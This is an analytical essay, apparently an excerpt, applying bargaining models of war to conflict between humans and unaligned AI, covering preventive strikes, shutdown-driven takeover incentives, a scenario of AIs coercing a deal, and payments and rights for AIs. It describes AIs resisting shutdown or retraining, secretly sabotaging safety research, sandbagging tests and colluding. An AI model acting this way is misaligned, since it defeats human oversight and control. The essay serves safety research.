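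Memory chips are a current example of why long-term contracts are valuable. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC was writing about phones and computers, so applying this to unaligned AI is an inference. An AI that could not sign such an agreement would have to compete for the other half or rent from a company that had signed one. Small lawful companies face much the same problem, so size and credit matter as well as legal status.

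Several American states deny AI legal personhood, so an AI there cannot legally hold these contracts itself. According to ITWeb, existing law holds the people who deploy an AI responsible for harm it does. If an agent paid its own costs and copied itself, there might be nobody to punish, and ITWeb also reports that no known regulation in force covers this case. This gap gives the agent only limited protection, because it could not sue a computing company that kept its money.

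Governments could also make computing companies check who their customers are. In Ånestrand's fictional scenario, there are very thorough checks in early 2027, and many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI. The computing companies oppose the checks because they make money from customers the checks would exclude, and some countries welcome the extra workers. These incentives are realistic. A company that checks carefully may lose business to one that does not, so the checks would restrict an unaligned AI's growth only if most large providers applied them.

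Lawful developers also depend on public consent. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in various ways, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

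The developers could own land, sign contracts and borrow money, but they still lost. This suggests that legal standing is only part of legitimacy, and that the public can withdraw the rest. The votes do not show how much growth the aligned side would lose, because developers can build elsewhere. If data centres became scarce, an unaligned AI that rented servers would also pay more. It would gain ground on the aligned side only if it could get computing power where the restrictions did not apply, or needed less of it to grow.

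An unaligned AI could also damage the aligned side's legitimacy. In Ånestrand's scenario, fraud and attacks by rogue AIs contribute to protests against AI, some with more than 50,000 people, and the leading developer's approval rating falls. Several hundred thousand rogue AIs also put resources into a movement for AI rights, and 20% of people come to support legal rights for AI. If public opinion moved this way, the aligned side could lose permission to build data centres, and unaligned AI could come closer to being allowed to own them.

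## Which side gains from striking first

Legal standing affects the chance of peace as well as the rate of growth. If people and an unaligned AI cannot hold each other to an agreement, they may fight even when an agreement would leave both better off. The risk rises when one side expects to become weaker, because this gives it a motive for preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a side attacks because it thinks its opponent is about to attack.

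### Why war needs an explanation

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a way to divide it that gives each side more than it can expect from fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. A conflict of goals therefore doesn't explain a war unless something also stops the two sides from settling.

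Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out a simple version of the model. Two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and the war destroys a fraction d. A can expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer a settlement if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

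The range is exactly d wide because the sides are dividing what war would have destroyed. If A has a 60% chance of winning (p) and war destroys 20% of what is at stake (d), A expects 48% from fighting and B expects 32%. Both sides do better with any settlement that gives A between 48% and 68%. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies this model to people and AI. It gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's payoff from war. The most B would let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

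Settlements can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win, since each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. But if both know p, Powell shows that B always does better by satisfying A than by fighting, however much it has to give up. If A held only 30% in the example, B would do better to raise A's share to 48% and keep 52% than to fight for an expected 32%.

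Powell thought this a poor description of 1939. Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler, not because it was unsure what would. Similarly, better tests of an AI's goals would not necessarily lead to peace, since they might convince people that they could not live with the AI. Powell attributed such wars to commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it.

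### When a declining side attacks

A shift in power creates a commitment problem. Suppose one side has a chance p1 of winning a war this year and a smaller chance p2 in any later year. The resources at stake are worth 1 this year and W in all later years together. W is 9 for a side that values each year 10% less than the one before, and 99 for a side that values each year 1% less.

If the declining side attacks now and wins, it keeps everything that the war does not destroy, now and later. Its expected payoff is

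p1(1 − d)(1 + W)

If it stays at peace, the most its rival can hand over in the present period is everything, which is worth 1. In later periods the rival is stronger and needs to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p2(1 − d) per period. The best the declining side can expect from peace is therefore

1 + p2(1 − d)W

Attacking is better if the first amount is larger than the second, or, after rearranging, if

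(p1 − p2)(1 − d)W > 1 − p1(1 − d)

The left side is what the declining side loses later by waiting. The right side is the most its rival can offer it now, beyond its present payoff from war. The rival would also lose from a war, so it would gladly promise a larger share of the later periods, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. In a 1987 passage that Goldstein quotes, the political scientist Jack Levy similarly argued that a declining state is less willing to accept concessions because it knows that its rival will probably be able to take them back.

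The table shows how many percentage points the chance of winning has to fall, from one period to the next, before an attack pays.

| Chance of winning now | W = 9, war destroys 20% | W = 99, war destroys 20% | W = 9, war destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.4 | 12.2 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 10.6 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| 10% | no fall is enough | 1.2 | no fall is enough |

A strong side is easier to provoke than a weak one, because its payoff from war is already high and its rival can offer little more. With W at 9 and d at 0.2, a side whose chance of winning is below 12.5% does not gain from attacking, even if that chance is about to drop to zero, as long as its rival offers enough in the meantime. But if its rival offers nothing, now or later, a side gains from fighting whenever its chance of winning is above zero.

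The fall has to happen within one period. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate the declining side a little each year, and peace can last until the declining side has almost no power left. Powell found that large, rapid shifts cause war in many models. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon for the related point that rational opponents may be able to avoid war by bargaining during a continuous shift.

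The earlier examples of growth fit this pattern. Suppose, crudely, that the aligned side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, that each period lasts a year, and that W is 9 and d is 0.2. If the rival grows at 60% a year and the aligned side at 48%, the aligned share never falls by more than about three points a year, so an attack is never worthwhile. If the rates are instead 600% and 480%, the share falls from 96.8% to 90.1% in the second year, twice the fall needed to justify an attack. The aligned side should then attack after one year, while it still leads by 30 to 1.

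The result for slow growth depends on how much the future matters (W). With W at 99, an attack becomes worthwhile after about seven years, at a lead of 43 to 1. Growth increases W because later years have more to divide. A side that cares about galaxies its descendants might settle has a very large W and might go to war over a decline too small to measure.

### If the aligned side is declining

Goldstein expects people to be the declining side because AI improves fairly predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains new abilities suddenly, and may come to speed up its own development. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out much weaker AIs, which would be little threat, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain. One of his examples of a preventive attack is Israel's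 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb.

Goldstein puts people on one side and AI on the other. But aligned AI also gets better with more data and computing power, and it works for people. So general progress in AI weakens the aligned side only if unaligned AI gains more from it, for example because it avoids the alignment tax. If both kinds improve equally, Goldstein's three trends raise the stakes of a war but don't change either side's chance of winning.

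If people's relative power is declining, they still have to find the unaligned AI and authorise an attack based on a forecast. In the fast example, the best time to attack comes when the aligned share has fallen by only about two percentage points. Goldstein adds that many people may assume AI will always be docile, and so put their chance of victory at 100%. People who expect to win at any time see no reason to hurry, so overconfidence could make them wait until an attack is no longer worthwhile.

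People may also have more to lose, because they are vulnerable to plagues and many data centres are in or near cities. Goldstein worries that the usual ways of limiting a war would fail, since an AI may have no civilians, cities or prisoners whose safety it could trade for that of ours. If war destroyed half of what people valued, the aligned side in the fast example would gain from attacking only after two years, when its lead had fallen to 9 to 1. Expected destruction therefore delays a preventive war, but it also means the war starts at worse odds and does more damage.

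Shutting down a small unaligned AI might do very little damage. If the operation destroyed only 1% of resources and had a 99% chance of success, an expected fall of about a fifth of a percentage point would justify it. To most people it would look more like the police seizing servers than a war, and no government would offer the AI a settlement first. The motive for preventive action is therefore strongest while the unaligned AI is small, which is also when it is hardest to find.

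Equal growth rates would remove the motive for preventive war, but the aligned side could still have a reason to attack. Powell points out that a state may fight because deterring an enemy for ever costs more than the expected cost of removing the threat. Suppose the aligned side has 97% of all resources and a 97% chance of winning, and has to spend 5% of the total every year on defence against an unaligned AI. Peace leaves it with 92%, and war leaves it with more on average if the fighting destroys less than about 5% of the total.

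### If the unaligned AI is declining

An unaligned AI in decline would usually also be the weaker side, and a weak side has little to gain from fighting if it can have a tolerable peace. But people might not offer one. If they intend to delete the AI, it loses nothing by attacking, however poor its chances, unless it cares about something that a failed attack would put at risk.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when an AI facing possible shutdown would gain from taking over. In the model, the AI earns one unit of reward per time step while it runs, and values each step 1% less than the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step. The AI can expect about 50 units in total if it cooperates, and 99 units minus the cost of the takeover if it takes over, so it gains by attacking if that cost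 is below about 49 units.

With the same discount rate and no losses from confrontation, the incentive would disappear only if shutdown were extremely unlikely. But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate deletion, the AI in the example would need more than a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt itself caused it no losses. With a 10% chance of success, it would attack only if people were more than about 9% likely to shut it down at each step. Threats of shutdown can therefore provoke an attack that the AI would otherwise put off.

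Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. If the AI would lose by attacking, they can leave it running. An AI that valued human control highly enough would never attack, however likely shutdown became. This describes an aligned AI's attitude to its own users, but does not settle whether it would help them attack an unaligned rival.

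The AI Futures Project published a scenario in 2026 in which an unaligned AI acts because it fears decline. By the time the US president orders the shutdown of Agent-4, an American model, stolen copies of it are already circulating. Agent-4 releases its weights publicly and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. It also works secretly with Deep-2, an unaligned Chinese model. By late 2027 the two models put their chance of taking over at only 10%. But they expect to lose their advantage soon, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3, an aligned model. They therefore decide to escalate the crisis to its peak immediately.

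The AIs first try to turn people against each other. Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response unless the United States stops its AI progress. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. The AIs conclude that they probably cannot start a war big enough to cripple the world's defences, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies, along with control of Earth.

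These terms are very good for a side with a 10% chance of victory. In the bargaining model, people with a 90% chance of winning would accept a quarter of the resources only if war destroyed at least 72% of what they valued. In the scenario, people accept so little partly because of the deaths a war would cause and partly because they would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. The AIs care so much about the size of their share that they accept a high risk of destruction. A declining AI could therefore get far more from a credible threat than from an attack.

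A scenario can show that a course of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo found this one a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he said similar things happen quite often in the crisis exercises his group runs. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The scenario's main author thought it equally plausible that the deal would break down, and chose the version in which the deal held largely because that version was easier to work out.

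An AI can expect to decline even if it isn't facing deletion. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical unaligned model, CoCo-Q, that a company uses in 2028 to write its software. CoCo-Q has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and the company will replace it with a more capable model within months. Even if the successor is also unaligned, it may not share CoCo-Q's goals. CoCo-Q is therefore declining relative to both people and other unaligned AIs.

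CoCo-Q sabotages safety research in ways that are hard to detect, and it never tries to take over. It notices security flaws in its data centre, but none of them gives it a plan good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. An early strike by a weak AI might similarly consist of small acts that make later models harder to control, without an open attack.

Retraining can have the same effect as replacement if it changes the AI's goals. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover doubles every year, but retraining has a 60% chance of changing the AI's goals each year. Waiting a year multiplies the chance of a takeover that serves its present goals by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so if the AI is going to attempt one, it does better to do so now. People could then face an attack from a less capable AI than they had prepared for, and they would be more likely to defeat it.

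### When each side expects to decline

In a contest between two sides, both shares cannot fall at once, but both sides can expect to lose ground if each focuses on its own problems. People may think mostly about the time they spend on oversight, while an unaligned AI may think mostly about the police, its unreliable partners and its lack of chips. Suppose each side believes its chance of winning is 50% now and will be 40% next year. With W at 9 and d at 0.2, an expected fall of 8.3 points is enough to make a side prefer fighting now, so both would.

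Accurate information would remove at least one of these motives, but it would be hard to get. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), writing mainly about the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. An unaligned AI that hides its servers and deliberately does badly on tests would be even harder to assess. It also could not easily reassure people, because evidence that it was growing slowly would reveal where it was and how to stop it.

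The two sides may also decline at different times. If the unaligned AI depends on human workers now but machines can replace them later, it first falls further behind the aligned side and then catches up. Its best plan may be to survive quietly until automation arrives. The aligned side has the stronger motive to attack, and that motive peaks near the turning point, when its lead is largest and about to shrink. In the earlier example of a boycott that weakened over 20 years, the turning point came in year 16, when the aligned side led by 4,600 to 1. Leaders with such a lead might find it hard to believe that waiting was dangerous.

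A rising side may also strike first because, as Goldstein notes, it can foresee the declining side's attack and try to get ahead of it. This matters most if surprise is a large advantage. Suppose two equal sides each win 65% of the time if they strike first, and war destroys 20% of the total. Each then expects 52% from a surprise attack. No division can give both of them 52%, so at least one always has a reason to attack. Powell stresses that settlements better than war still exist in such cases, but neither side can trust the other not to strike.

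A surprise attack on an AI might work only if it disabled every copy at once. An AI that attacked first might target communications, power or the few people who could order a response. Nobody knows how much either side would gain by striking first. If copies of the AI are spread widely enough, neither side may be able to win quickly, which would make a first strike less attractive to both.

### Doubts from relations between states

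Researchers who study preventive war between countries disagree about how much AI would increase the danger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence if it promised to transform the balance of power. They set out the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack, applied them to three scenarios, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on the technology than to stop another state from gaining one.

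*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives practical reasons to doubt a proposal that the United States and China deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would have reliable enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

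*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* takes the opposite view, arguing that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published opinion. They also explain why the danger may be smaller than a simple model suggests. A rival expects to lose less by waiting if it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the leading state will gain one, or that the leading state would use that advantage to destroy others. The same is true if the rival expects to catch up later.

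Some of these doubts also apply to a contest with unaligned AI. People would lack good intelligence and a clear threshold, and copies of the AI on rented servers could be harder to find than a rival country's data centres. An unaligned AI would have to guess whether people would discover it, whether a successor would share its goals, and how fast its rivals were improving. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to wait.

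Attacking a nuclear state is extremely dangerous because it can retaliate, but an unaligned AI may own nothing except some money and a few rented machines. People would also not be attacking a country and risking its citizens' lives. Both differences make early action against an unaligned AI more likely than war between states. The AI, for its part, has less to lose by fighting than a state does, because it may be deleted if it loses its lead, whereas a state usually survives.

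Burdette and Demelash's comparison between keeping a monopoly and preventing one suggests that the aligned side might be more likely to strike first, although they were not writing about unaligned AI. The aligned side starts with something like a monopoly on law, chip production and advanced AI, and it would attack from a position of strength to keep that monopoly. An unaligned AI that attacked to stop the aligned side from pulling further ahead would be in the position that Burdette and Demelash consider less likely to lead to war. The analogy is weakest if people have already decided to shut the AI down, because it can then no longer choose to live with a stronger rival.

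### Capping the growth of AI

Goldstein suggests that governments could reduce the danger by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI. Under the strike condition, a cap keeps the yearly fall in the declining side's chance of winning below the level at which that side would attack. If a cap reduced the two sides' growth rates from 600% and 480% to 60% and 48%, the aligned share would fall a tenth as fast. A decline steep enough to make war worthwhile within a year or two could become slow enough for the sides to settle by bargaining, at least if W is around 9.

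The cap has to bind both sides. If only lawful companies obeyed it, unaligned AI would gain on them faster than before, and the cap would create the shift in power it was supposed to prevent. But if unaligned AI is in decline, it has a reason to accept a limit on everyone. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 want such a limit because American progress would soon make them irrelevant.

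To enforce that limit, inspectors first have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. It takes nearly a year to make enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three models design to enforce their agreement. Governments believe Consensus-1 will enforce only an arms control treaty, and many do not know that it will also hand over most of space. Because nobody can inspect Consensus-1, people who rely on it to enforce the limit are relying on the same kind of promise they could not trust before.

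A further difficulty, according to Goldstein, is that some bargains themselves shift power. He compares them to the dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage in the next conflict. If people let an unaligned AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and has to rely on people not to use it. A cap on growth is easier to agree on if it freezes the balance of power than if it requires one side to give up its means of defence.

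### Deals with AIs that expect to be replaced

Redwood Research proposes to pay early unaligned AIs for their help. One such AI, CoCo-Q, would reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, report security flaws, and explain how its copies signal to each other. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that would later spend it on whatever the AI wanted, as long as this did no harm. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

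Offering an AI resources in return for not attempting a takeover is more promising with weak AIs than with strong ones. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, has a 1% chance of taking over, and expects a takeover to destroy 20% of all future resources. An attempt is then worth 0.8% of those resources to it. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word, they have to offer it 1.6%. If its chance of taking over were 10%, they would have to offer 16%. An AI with modest wants, such as its own continued operation or better treatment of animals, might accept far less than either offer.

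The early AI could also side with a later unaligned AI and hope for a reward. But the later AI does not exist yet, so it cannot negotiate, while people can. Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who is considering betraying the defenders. Paying off every possible traitor in a city would cost too much, but a company might need to pay only one AI or a few.

Redwood Research regards people's credibility as the main obstacle. An AI cannot sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may not remember the negotiation. Companies also routinely tell AIs untrue things to test them, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The proposed foundation would have trustees to represent the AI's interests, so the AI would not have to trust the company alone. Companies could also keep small promises now and agree never to lie in messages that carry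 a special mark.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a stronger side's promises of restraint are hard to believe, and both apply here. A penalty that seems large now may be trivial compared with what the stronger side can gain later by breaking its word. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest consider guarantees that would make it difficult or impossible for the stronger side to break its promise, but many of the most effective ones depend on technology that nobody has developed.

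The AI may also break the deal by promising to stop sabotaging research and then continuing in secret. Redwood Research hopes that delayed payment would discourage this, because the AI would get its reward only if people stayed in control and later found no evidence of cheating. Delayed payment works best with an AI that expects people to stay in control. A deal would be much less secure with an AI that is gaining power relative to people, because the AI might accept the payment, wait, and attack once its chances had improved.

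### Contract and property rights

Goldstein's broader remedy is to make peace more valuable. He and Peter Salib argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) for giving AI systems basic legal rights, and he cites that work for the idea that contract and property rights would help people and AIs trade. This idea has some support in research on war between countries, where one hypothesis is that trading partners are less likely to fight because war would interrupt their trade. A rising power that is content with existing arrangements also has less reason to overturn them.

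Under the strike condition, trade could discourage the declining side from attacking. Suppose trade during peace gives that side an extra 5% of the disputed resources in every period, and the rising side cannot take this gain back. With W at 9, these gains add up to half of one period's resources. A declining side with a 60% chance of winning would then tolerate a fall of about 14 points, instead of 7, before attacking.

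The effect of trade depends largely on whether the declining side's gains are secure. If the rising side can later demand all the profits, the declining side expects to get only the first period's 5%, which raises the fall it would tolerate by less than one point. Courts could protect the gains only if they could enforce their judgments against the stronger side. People would have to let an AI win cases against them while they are stronger, and the AI would have to accept judgments after it became strong enough to ignore them.

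Rights protect a declining AI better than they protect declining people. An AI that can own servers, collect its debts and plan for a future has something to lose by attacking, and people give up little by offering these things while they control the courts. If people are declining instead, they need the AI to respect their property after it no longer needs their labour. Giving the AI property does not ensure that, because trade with people may then be worth little to it.

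Rights would also change how fast each side grows. Suppose, as before, that alignment cuts the aligned side's growth from 60% to 48%, while hiding and the lack of legal standing cut the unaligned AI's growth to 42%. If legal rights restored half of the AI's lost growth, it would grow at 51% and start to gain on the aligned side. The motive for preventive war would then shift from the AI to people.

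A government could try to offset this by taxing AI property, limiting what an AI may own, or granting rights only to systems that accept inspection. Each restriction makes the rights less valuable to the AI, and an AI that expects to do better in hiding will not accept the terms. The terms have to leave the AI better off than if it hid or attacked, without letting it grow so fast that people would rather fight than wait. Such terms may exist when the unaligned AI is weak and its wants are modest, but they are much harder to find if it wants as large a share of the future as it can get.
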